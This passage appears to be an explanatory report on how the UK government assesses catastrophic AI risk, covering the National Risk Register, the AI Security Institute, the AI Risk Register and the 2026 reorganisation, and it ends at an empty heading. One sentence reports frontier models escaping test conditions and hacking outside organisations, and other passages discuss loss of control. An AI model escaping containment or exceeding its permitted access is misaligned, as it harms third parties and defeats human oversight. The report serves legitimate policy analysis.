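# Which government bodies assess catastrophic AI risk, and how AI safety institutes inform national risk assessments

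## National risk assessments, AI safety institutes and the jobs divided between them

A national risk assessment is a government's comparison of the serious emergencies and threats its country could face, usually by likelihood and impact. Officials score floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks on common scales so that ministers and planners can decide what to prepare for. An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, though some of these institutes now go by other names. The UK has both. Its risk assessment is the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which has a public version called the National Risk Register (NRR). Its institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

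If a government tester finds that a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, AISI can report the result, sometimes directly to the Prime Minister. In November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed the Prime Minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham's response included a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs and which the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Before such a warning can become part of a national risk assessment, someone has to turn it into an event that planners can picture,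 estimate how likely and how bad that event is, and make a department responsible for preparing for it.

### What makes an AI risk catastrophic

UK planners use "catastrophic" for the top score on a five-point impact scale. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes risks with this score as those with the biggest impacts, such as large numbers of casualties and high economic costs. For AI, the word mostly refers to an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, AI help with a biological or chemical weapon, or loss of control of AI systems.

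In the infrastructure case, attackers use a model to find and exploit weaknesses in the computers that run water, power or hospitals. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that defends the UK online, has said the country should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times. Lesser attacks may already be happening. Burnham said the speed and nature of a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work.

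A person who wants to spread a pathogen or make a nerve agent normally needs training and practical know-how, and a capable AI model could supply some of that expertise. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* makes the general point that more capable systems create new biological risks and could lower the barriers to harmful activity.

Loss of control means a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it more narrowly, as a state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The institute, a US think tank, calls this state hypothetical, but legislators have begun to write rules for it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, cite California's Senate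 Bill 53, a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The UK government has been slower to define AI loss of control. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the technology department defined the term and whether other departments shared the definition. The minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 5 March by describing AISI's research but gave no definition.

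Intelligence agencies have long experience studying people who want to attack infrastructure or use weapons. Loss of control over an AI system can happen without anyone intending harm, which makes it the hardest of these dangers to fit into existing arrangements for assessing risk.

### Five jobs

Dealing with any of these dangers takes five kinds of work, and governments tend to give them to different kinds of body.

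| Job | Kind of body that usually does it | UK example, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | AI safety institute | AISI |
| Judging threats | Intelligence or cyber security agency | NCSC |
| Scoring national risks | Central resilience unit, working with ministries | Lead government departments, using a common method |
| Owning a risk | Ministry | Lead government department |
| Responding to an emergency | Ministry, emergency services and a central crisis unit | Lead government department, with the COBR Directorate coordinating |

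Testing is the narrowest of these jobs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before and after release, in areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Its staff can establish that a model writes working attack code, while the intelligence and cyber agencies assess who would use that code and against whom. Both kinds of body may comment on the same events. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their test conditions and hacked outside organisations, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight. His warning followed worrying research from AISI, as UKTN reported in *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026).

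A risk owner is the body answerable for assessing a risk and preparing for it. In the UK, this is the lead government department with day-to-day responsibility for the issue or sector. Narayan (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, confirmed to Parliament that every risk in the NSRA has such a department. The same department also assesses how likely and how damaging the risk is, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Largely the same officials therefore score and own a risk, although these are separate jobs in principle. The Cabinet Office justifies this arrangement by saying that these departments have the expertise, contacts and powers. However, a department might understate a risk that it would have to fund or be blamed for. As a check, panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review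 the risks.

Responding to a risk involves more departments than the one that owns it. The UK government gives the example of a national power cut in an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. The energy department, as risk owner, would concentrate on restoring power with the National Energy System Operator. Every department would deal with the effects on its own sector, such as hospitals or schools, and the Cabinet Office would help them coordinate quickly.

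It is harder to say which bodies would do the same jobs if an AI system got out of control. When asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control, Narayan (2026), in a second answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated word for word his reply to the question about its definition. Response has since been given a dedicated body, at least on paper. The 2026 Budget put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

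These bodies' place in government can also change. In July 2026, the UK government broke up its technology department and gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AISI, under its *Machinery of Government changes*. This put the testers under the department that had been running the national risk process. In the United States, by contrast, the main testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department.

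### Test result, threat judgement, risk score

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do under stated conditions, using recorded attempts at set tasks as evidence. Each result holds only for one model, in one set-up, at one time. AISI warned in July 2026 that tests run with little computing power can lead officials to underestimate a model, so they should read any cyber result alongside the computing budget behind it, as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The day-to-day users of AISI's findings are AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts.

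The testers do not estimate how likely anyone is to come to harm. Researchers also separate testing from risk estimation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists system evaluations under one heading, and downstream impact, risk analysis and prediction under another.

Intelligence analysts assess which people and states have the motive and means to do harm, using secret reporting, past incidents and technical evidence. They look months or a few years ahead, mostly for ministers, officials and the organisations that have to defend themselves, and they express their confidence in set phrases. When Narayan spoke about cyber defence in October 2026, he cited an NCSC warning that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, as Eastern Eye reported in *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber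 defences against AI threats*. With loss of control of AI, there may be no hostile state or gang to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes using the agencies' "indications and warning" method for this risk, in which analysts list in advance the signs that would come before a disaster and then watch for them.

National risk assessors have to produce something that emergency planners can use. For each risk, they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is a severe but plausible version of the event that excludes highly unlikely extremes. They use data and expert judgement to score its impact and its likelihood over two years for malicious risks and five years for the rest. Their readers are planners in government and, for the public register, local responders, businesses and charities. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, from the 2023 register, describes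 the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) as a representative range of risks, rather than a complete list, from which planners can prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share.

A risk register's scenario can differ widely from a threat judgement about the same sector. The Record, a cyber security news site, described both for nuclear power. The scenario, from an older register, was a cyber attack on the computers controlling a reactor, which might force a controlled shutdown and a long loss of electricity. The NCSC judged that ransomware was almost certainly the most likely disruptive threat to the sector. Planners can use the scenario to rehearse for a shutdown, but the NCSC's judgement is more useful to a security manager deciding how to spend this year's budget.

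The UK's scoring method can be applied to AI. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that 64 experts in Australia used it to assess five national-scale AI threats, including unreliable actions by AI agents, and found current mitigations inadequate.

The length of the assessment period is more of a problem. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of April 2026, the ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis (2026) cited AISI's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. If that pace held, capabilities would double six times in a two-year assessment period, a 64-fold increase on AISI's measure. A likelihood estimate that was sound at the start of the period could be badly wrong by the end. The government says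 it keeps reassessing national risks between editions of the register, but that helps only if new test results reach the people who score the risks.

### An imagined finding

For example, AISI might test an unreleased model on a mock-up of a water company's network and find that, in four attempts out of ten, the model gets from an office computer to the pump controls without human help. AISI would record that rate, the computing budget and the limits of the test, which might include out-of-date software and the absence of a security team watching the network. The developer would see the findings and might tighten the model's safeguards before release.

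The four-in-ten test result would be one input among several for analysts at the NCSC. They would also want to know whether the developer planned to sell the model to everyone or only to vetted customers, which criminal groups or states had already targeted water companies, whether a real company's defences would catch the intruder, and how soon a freely downloadable model would be as capable. The AI Security Institute has found that recent open models match the cyber ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. So even after an alarming test result, they may judge the risk to be low for the next few months if hardly anyone has access to the model, but much higher for the year after. Suppose the analysts conclude that an AI-assisted attempt on a British utility is likely within two years.

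The obvious place for this finding in the national risk assessment is the scenario for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, which is new in the 2026 register, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden event, and risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks worsen acute ones. The department that owns the water scenario would therefore have to consider how the AISI and NCSC work changes its assessment.

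The likelihood score might rise by a band, or it might stay the same, because one of the register's bands runs from 5% to 25% and a real increase in danger can fall within it. The impact score might also stay the same, since losing water harms a household equally whether a model or a person broke into the water company's systems. But if AI let attackers hit several water companies in the same week, the officials would have to rewrite the scenario.

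AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model and found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. The week after Anthropic announced the model, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis wrote to business leaders with AISI's finding and urged them to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting. They did not need a risk score to do this, and outsiders cannot check whether the finding also changed a score in the NSRA. The UK government says it added the new water entry because of experience of reported cyber attacks on the sector, which is a different kind of evidence from a model test.

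### Why the public sees only part of it

The NSRA is classified, presumably because a full account of a country's weaknesses would help anyone planning to attack it. The public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register*, is still fairly extensive, with 95 risks in the 2026 edition. Ministers based the 2023 edition directly on the NSRA for the first time, and said in it that they had left information out only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. According to the 2026 guide, some highly sensitive areas are unpublished or have no separate entry.

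Publishing test results raises similar difficulties. A detailed record of how a model broke into a network, or of which questions drew out useful advice about a pathogen, could serve as instructions. Testers also rely on developers for access to unreleased models and for technical details that competitors would like to have, and developers would have a reason to share less if they expected those details to be published. AISI does publish some of its work, including the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, a first public overview of two years of testing. But an overview of trends need not include everything that officials learn about a particular model. Even the directors' letter of November 2026 was one that AISI published at the Prime Minister's request.

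A risk's absence from the public register is therefore hard to interpret. The government may have scored the risk but kept the score secret, used another scenario to represent the same consequences, or put the risk on a different list, or nobody may have assessed it. For loss of control, the explanation is at least partly public. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in February 2026 that such scenarios were in the AI Risk Register, a separate list that the technology department kept.

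## How the UK Cabinet Office assesses national risks

Officials across government write the entries in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates other departments, sets the method and runs the process through its COBR Directorate, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet in a crisis. The Cabinet Office formed the directorate in 2025 by merging the Resilience Directorate, which worked on long-term preparation, with the COBR Unit, which handled emergencies. In June 2026 James Frith, answering for the government, told MPs that the directorate leads the whole resilience system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

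Every risk in the NSRA has a lead government department, as Kanishka Narayan confirmed in a written answer to Parliament on 24 December 2025. The Cabinet Office expects that department to identify serious risks in its area and ensure that response and recovery plans exist. Some risk owners are government organisations other than departments.

This lead-department rule follows the ordinary division of work in government, so departments should not have to argue about who is in charge once a disaster has begun. The rule is easiest to apply when the damage falls in one sector. For example, the health department would handle a failure of hospital computers whether a criminal, a faulty software update or an AI agent had caused it. But AI can make many kinds of emergency more likely, and under this rule each department considers AI only as it affects the risks assigned to that department.

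### Writing the scenario

A chapter in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* gives the fullest public account of how the Cabinet Office assesses national risks. Officials identify risks by consulting UK departments, the devolved governments, the government's scientific community, universities, industry and partner agencies. A risk qualifies for the public register if it would do substantial harm to the UK's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. The chapter describes no formal procedure for a body such as the AI Security Institute (AISI) to nominate a risk.

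Officials used to revise the whole assessment at once. The register of August 2023 drew on an NSRA completed in 2022, so its judgements were at least seven months old on publication. The 2025 edition was the first to follow a rolling process, in which officials can add or revise a risk whenever the evidence improves or circumstances change. In principle, this suits AI better because new models appear every few months.

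The risk owner then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario. According to older guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every risk needs one because officials might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Under the guidance, the event should be "challenging yet plausible", and the evidence for it can include intelligence reports, accurate datasets and historical precedent. A new kind of AI disaster would have no precedent and little data, but these are only examples of evidence, so an owner could presumably cite tests of AI models too.

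Planning for a single scenario can leave a country unprepared for a different emergency. Before Covid-19, the UK's worst-case pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza. The government has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. It is now reviewing the NSRA's method, partly to consider several scenarios for a risk, and plans to apply the lessons from 2027. Using several scenarios could help with AI, where a single one would have to represent very different failures.

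### Scoring likelihood

Officials estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because these can change much more quickly. They then convert the percentage into a score. The bands below are the same in the 2025 register and the 2026 guide, and the phrases come from the 2025 register.

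| Score | Chance within the period | Equivalent phrase used by intelligence analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | From "unlikely" (25–35%) up to "almost certain" (95–100%) |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

The likelihood labels can mislead readers who haven't seen the scale. Intelligence analysts call a 5–25% chance "highly unlikely", but it gets the second-highest score in the NSRA, and the 2026 guide calls the same band "high" when discussing a pandemic. The UK government explains that the top band starts at 25% because all the risks in the NSRA are relatively unlikely. Each of the middle bands spans a fivefold range, so a risk can become more likely without its score changing.

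Departments assess non-malicious risks using data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, they weigh whether anyone intends to carry out the attack, whether they are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is. An AI model that finds and exploits software flaws would mainly increase capability, since it gives attackers skills they lacked. Defenders can use similar models to repair their systems, which would reduce vulnerability.

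Loss of control over an AI system fits neither approach well. If no person intended the harm, it would seem to belong with the accidents, on the five-year scale, but accident estimates rely on records of how often similar events have happened, and no such record exists for this kind of disaster. Officials designed the questions about capability and vulnerability for human attackers, though they would still make sense for an AI system working against its operators.

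### Scoring impact

Officials score the harm in the scenario on seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which covers deaths, injuries, illness and the need for evacuation or shelter
- essential services, such as healthcare, water, energy and telecommunications
- the economy
- behaviour, including public outrage
- security, including the effects on the police, the armed forces and the borders
- the international order, including the UK's relations with other countries
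- the environment

Officials score each dimension from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the scores into one overall score. Neither the 2025 method chapter nor the 2026 guide gives a formula for combining the scores, though the guide says the most severe consequences drive the result. The 2025 register includes some of the thresholds.

| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
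|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The scale cannot show how much worse the gravest AI risks are than other disasters that get the top score. A chemical attack that killed 1,500 people and an engineered pandemic that killed 15 million would both score 5 for deaths. That may be enough to decide whether the country needs an emergency plan, but ministers could not tell from the score that the pandemic was ten thousand times deadlier. Scores also mainly measure harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad, so most of the damage from a worldwide AI disaster would not count.

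Officials also record how confident they are in the two scores. They consider the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the result. The register shows this uncertainty as lines extending from a risk's point on the chart. Two risks with the same score can rest on very different evidence. Officials have long records of floods, for example, but an estimate for an AI-assisted attack would depend much more on judgement.

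### Who challenges and approves the scores

The expert panels draw their members from industry, charities, universities and government. They correct or add to the information from the department that owns the risk, point out uncertainties, help resolve inconsistent impact scores and identify long-term trends that affect the risk. When identifying trends, a panel could ask whether the department has allowed for progress in AI. The government says that the experts challenge and the department assesses, which suggests that a panel can press a department to change a score but cannot overrule it.

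Scientific advisers also work outside the panels. The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, helped with the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, an internal study of whether the country could cope with its worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team looked for flaws in the study, covering 23 types of emergency response. However, a good preparedness score is reliable only if the scenario is right, and no one tests the response to events that the risk assessment leaves out.

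The government does not explain in the 2025 method chapter or the 2026 guide who gives final approval to a score. Ministers oversee the wider system through the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee that the Prime Minister set up in July 2024. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, chaired it in June 2025, according to the government's update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. Ministers probably approve the assessment as a whole, but the committee's published role is to oversee work on medium- and long-term resilience, which need not involve checking individual scores.

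### What reaches the public register

The National Risk Register (NRR) covers only acute risks, meaning separate events that could require an emergency response. For most of them, it gives a scenario, a likelihood, an impact and the help that responders would need. The government groups some of the most sensitive risks and plots each group at its members' average score. In the 2025 edition, for example, all cyber attacks on infrastructure share one point on the chart.

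Averaging scores protects secrets, but it also makes changes hard to see. If officials raised the likelihood score of one scenario in a group of ten by a full point, the group's average would rise by only a tenth of a point, which the public would probably not notice.

The government shares the NSRA with local resilience forums but not with the public. These forums are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that prepare for emergencies in each area, and they use the NSRA to write risk registers for their own communities. The Welsh Government also has its own classified register, which adapts the risks in the NSRA to conditions in Wales.

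### AI as a long-term challenge

The government counts AI as a chronic risk, so AI has no entry of its own in the NSRA and no likelihood or impact score of its own in the public register. Officials removed chronic risks from the NSRA, and the register last included them in 2020. In the 2025 edition, the government explained that estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that are continuous and affect whole systems. It instead uses "futures and systems thinking" to help policymakers work out what these risks could mean for their areas.

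The government at first kept its analysis of chronic risks secret, apart from a list of topics. The list included "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", encryption and the dominance of global technology companies. On 8 July 2025 the government published a version for planners, businesses and charities, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks. In an April 2026 letter, four MPs, Berry, Collins and colleagues (2026), asked for Parliament and the public to see the analysis for managing the chronic technology risks, including AI.

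The government's examples of AI as a chronic risk are fairly mild. The 2025 register mentions misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. In its July 2026 report on resilience, the Cabinet Office discussed AI and other new technology as a danger to jobs, the economy and social trust, and warned about cyber attacks and deepfakes. Neither passage mentions AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the July edition does not list a loss-of-control scenario among the additions.

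There is a good case for treating AI this way, because it is a general technology and a hospital or a water company would learn very little from a single "AI disaster" entry about what to prepare for. However, the chronic analysis does not produce the scenarios the government uses to check its emergency plans, so AI affects those plans only if the owners of other risks take it into account. The government requires them to do this at every update, and officials also encourage them to look for linked and compound risks, as Jarvis told Parliament in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2026). AI could well produce a compound emergency if attackers used the same model against power, water and communications at once.

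### The register of July 2026

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. Defence Online (2026) reported that it added seven risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, interference in the democratic process, and "digital resilience failure", a widespread breakdown of IT systems. The guide to the register also describes new entries for disruption to data infrastructure, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. Together, the two sources list eight new risks, so the government may have counted some of them together.

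Ministers connected the changes with AI. Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that AI gives criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks, Infosecurity Magazine reported. In its guide, the UK government says that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and easier for less skilled people to launch. But the government does not attribute any particular score to AI in the guide, and it gives other reasons for adding particular risks, such as past attacks in the case of the water entry. The digital failure entry draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

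### The water entry

In the new water scenario, according to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker gets into a water company's operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and treatment works. The attacker then installs destructive malware, and the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. A large population loses water and wastewater services. Recovery could take several months, and people could die or suffer physical or mental harm.

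The guide does not name the owner of this risk. Under the lead-department rule, it is presumably the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which is responsible for water policy in England. Infosecurity Magazine gives the government's estimate of the likelihood as 5–25%, a score of 4. Malicious risks are assessed over two years, so this is the chance of at least one such attack by about mid-2028. The impact is rated moderate, a score of 3, with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

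That impact score looks low compared with the one for an accidental loss of drinking water. The 2025 register put this risk in the lowest row for impact. By July 2026 officials had raised it to 5, or catastrophic, after further analysis found that it would affect essential services much more than they had thought. It is now in the same box on the chart as a pandemic. The change suggests that gaps in the analysis can leave a score badly wrong for years, even for a familiar danger.

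The cyber attack may score lower because it involves one company's systems, while the accidental scenario may affect many more people. Alternatively, the published score could easily be an average for the whole group of cyber attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reports the same likelihood and impact for the water attack and the new attacks on data infrastructure and police systems, and the 2026 guide still plots cyber attacks under one number. If the score is an average, the classified score for water could be higher or lower than the public one.

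The cyber group was rated as having a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact in both January 2025 and July 2026. During those 18 months, AISI reported rapid growth in frontier models' cyber-attack capabilities. Officials may have judged that better defences offset this growth, or raised their estimates without crossing into the next band. The group's new members could also have changed its average. The public score is too coarse to show which explanation is right.

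### Whether AISI's evidence enters a score

No public document shows that evidence from AISI has been used in an NSRA score. The 2026 guide doesn't mention AISI, and neither the method chapter in the 2025 register nor the description of risk assessment in the Cabinet Office's July 2026 report names it as a contributor. The government says it monitors how current and emerging AI capabilities affect the risks in the register, but not whose tests it uses.

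AISI's findings could still reach the people who score risks through the intelligence and security agencies, which contribute to the NSRA, since AISI shares its work with national security partners. Defra or another risk owner could also ask AISI what current models can do, and AISI staff could join a review panel as government experts. At least one of these probably happens, because ministers follow AISI's cyber results closely. AISI's move into the Cabinet Office should have made such contact easier, but all of these routes are inferred.

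## The UK government's AI risk register and its owners

The AI Risk Register grew out of the UK's plans for regulating AI, which helps to explain why it is separate from the National Risk Register (NRR) that emergency planners use. In March 2023 the government proposed that existing regulators, such as those for competition, medicines and data protection, should each handle AI in their own areas. They could all miss a danger that fell between their remits, so the government also proposed a central team to monitor AI risks across the economy. Many of those risks, such as biased hiring software, would never cause the kind of emergency that the NRR covers.

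CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* reports that the National Risk Register first described AI as a chronic risk in August 2023 and mentioned the planned central team. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register barely covered AI. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reports that he wanted the Prime Minister to set up an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council. By July 2026, Jones was the minister presenting the new register to Parliament, and it still had no separate entry for AI.

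### The Central AI Risk Function

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) in autumn 2023 and introduced the AI Risk Register the same year, as the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in September 2024. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the response to the consultation on the 2023 proposals, gives the fullest account of the plan. The department had recruited people with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to examine AI risks continuously and judge whether the government's and regulators' measures were working. The register would be a "single source of truth" for regulators, departments and outside groups.

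In February 2024 an MP asked what criteria the department used for adding a risk to the register. Saqib Bhatti, answering for DSIT, listed factors that the team would consider, including what models can do, how developers release them, who uses them and how far existing measures reduce the danger. He did not say how serious a risk had to be to be added. AISI, which belonged to the same department, tests what models can do, so its results would have been natural evidence for the register. Ministers did not say whether CAIRF used them.

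The register gives a likelihood and an impact for each risk, according to another 2024 answer on Parallel Parliament. The Cabinet Office says such estimates work less well for chronic risks, including AI, but it was talking about AI as a whole, while DSIT was scoring individual risks from AI. This suggests that at least some AI risks are specific enough for officials to score. It is not public whether DSIT used the same scales and time periods as the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). If it did not, officials could not simply copy scores between the register and the NSRA.

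Bhatti explained that CAIRF also found owners across government for the risks, while DSIT kept responsibility for measures that cut across departments. For example, if CAIRF recorded a risk that chatbots would help people make poisons, the Home Office might own that risk because of its work on terrorism, and DSIT might deal with the chatbots' safeguards.

The arrangement relied on departments cooperating. When an MP asked whether DSIT had to act by a deadline once a risk was on the register, Bhatti gave no deadline and said the right plan depended on the risk. He added that DSIT was often neither the lead department nor the risk owner. CAIRF could identify a department as the owner, but none of these answers suggests that it could make that department act.

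### The promise to publish

Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, told Parliament on 6 February 2024 that DSIT would hold targeted consultations on the register from that spring. Soon afterwards, an MP asked how many risks were on the register. In its reply on Parallel Parliament, her department gave no number but said the government had committed to publishing the register and would start in spring 2024.

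Labour came to power that July, and in December a peer asked whether the new government would introduce the register its predecessor had announced. Lord Vallance, a minister, replied that the register already existed and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. He did not repeat the promise to publish it. The government does not appear to have since published any edition of the register or any results from the consultation.

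Some of the register is presumably too sensitive to release because it covers national security. But the NSRA also contains sensitive material, and the Cabinet Office still publishes an edited version, the NRR. DSIT could have published an edited version of its register too, especially for the many AI risks unrelated to weapons or hacking.

### Loss of control on a separate list

Jarvis's written answer of 25 February 2026 is the best evidence of what the register contains. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had asked whether the next NRR would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not say whether it would. He pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks and said that DSIT's register covered the "full spectrum" of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss-of-control scenarios.

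Officials had therefore considered loss of control in enough detail to write scenarios for it. But a scenario in DSIT's AI Risk Register does not have the same practical effect as one in the NSRA, which the government shares with local resilience forums and uses to check whether the country could cope. No minister has described the register as having either use. A hospital or police force that has not seen the register can plan for its scenarios only if the department that owns the risk passes on the relevant parts.

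The NRR already has scenarios for power cuts and network failures, so local planners may not lose much if losing control of an AI system would cause one of those. They would still need to know how this cause differs. Engineers can repair power lines after a storm has passed, but an AI system that was still running might interfere with repairs, and responders might have to disconnect equipment they normally rely on. A general power-cut scenario gives them no reason to practise this.

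Scrutiny is also harder because outsiders do not know how many loss-of-control scenarios there are, what happens in them, how officials scored them or which departments own them. Jarvis was answering for the Cabinet Office, so that department knew at least the outline of DSIT's list, but his answer does not show whether the officials who run the NSRA had studied the scenarios. They may have studied them and decided that the chronic category was enough, or they may have left the subject to DSIT. MPs could criticise either decision if they knew about it, but ministers have told them little more than that the scenarios exist.

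### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. On 22 July, the UK government published a fact sheet showing where DSIT's work would go. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. Other functions went to two enlarged departments, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

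| Responsibility | Before 20 July 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | AI Taskforce, in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| AI minister | Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT | Narayan, attending Cabinet, with a joint post in the Cabinet Office and DBIST |
| Prime Minister's adviser on AI | Jade Leung | Leung until the end of September; no successor announced |
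| Testing models | AISI, within DSIT | AISI, under the Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation policy | DSIT | DBIST |
| Online safety, disinformation and the Government Digital Service | DSIT | DCMS |
| AI Risk Register | CAIRF, within DSIT | Not public |
| NSRA | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office |

The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet is a new body that combines Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government said in the fact sheet that AISI was moving to the Cabinet Office, and said two days later that it was moving to the new office. The two statements probably mean the same thing.

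Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. He had previously worked under the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, who lost her job in the change of government. He leads the new Taskforce, and its chair is Lord Vallance, who had told Parliament about the AI Risk Register in 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the head of the civil service, Antonia Romeo, but Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce also shares an office with the First Secretary of State, Louise Haigh. In August the government put a senior official, Ollie Ilott, in charge of the Taskforce's work, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported.

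Narayan does not lead on every AI risk. He said in October that Jarvis, as security minister, would run a cross-government programme to strengthen cyber defences, according to Eastern Eye.

Burnham has also lost his full-time adviser on AI. Leung was both the Prime Minister's adviser and AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September, when she stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the Taskforce, and also took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government promised a new adviser "in due course" but does not appear to have named one.

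### Who holds the register now

The government does not appear to have said publicly who has held the AI Risk Register since July 2026. It mentioned neither the register nor CAIRF in the fact sheet or the Taskforce announcement. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted that the government gave few details of the Taskforce's remit.

The record of CAIRF before the reorganisation is also incomplete. Lord Vallance described it to Parliament as an existing body in February 2025. A year later Jarvis mentioned only DSIT's register, not the team that kept it, and CAIRF could have merged with another team by then. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* calls Peter Wallich a former "senior AI risk manager" at AISI who helped prepare the government for advanced AI. AISI evidently did some of the government's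 risk work, but his job title is only weak evidence that it kept the register.

The register's most likely holder is the Taskforce or another team in the Cabinet Office, because AI strategy moved there. This is only an inference, and officials may have stopped updating the register. Someone also needs to take over the measures that DSIT was responsible for. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* still encourages departments to keep a log of AI risks and share it with the CAIRF team at DSIT, although DSIT no longer exists as a department.

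### Whether AI belongs at the centre of government

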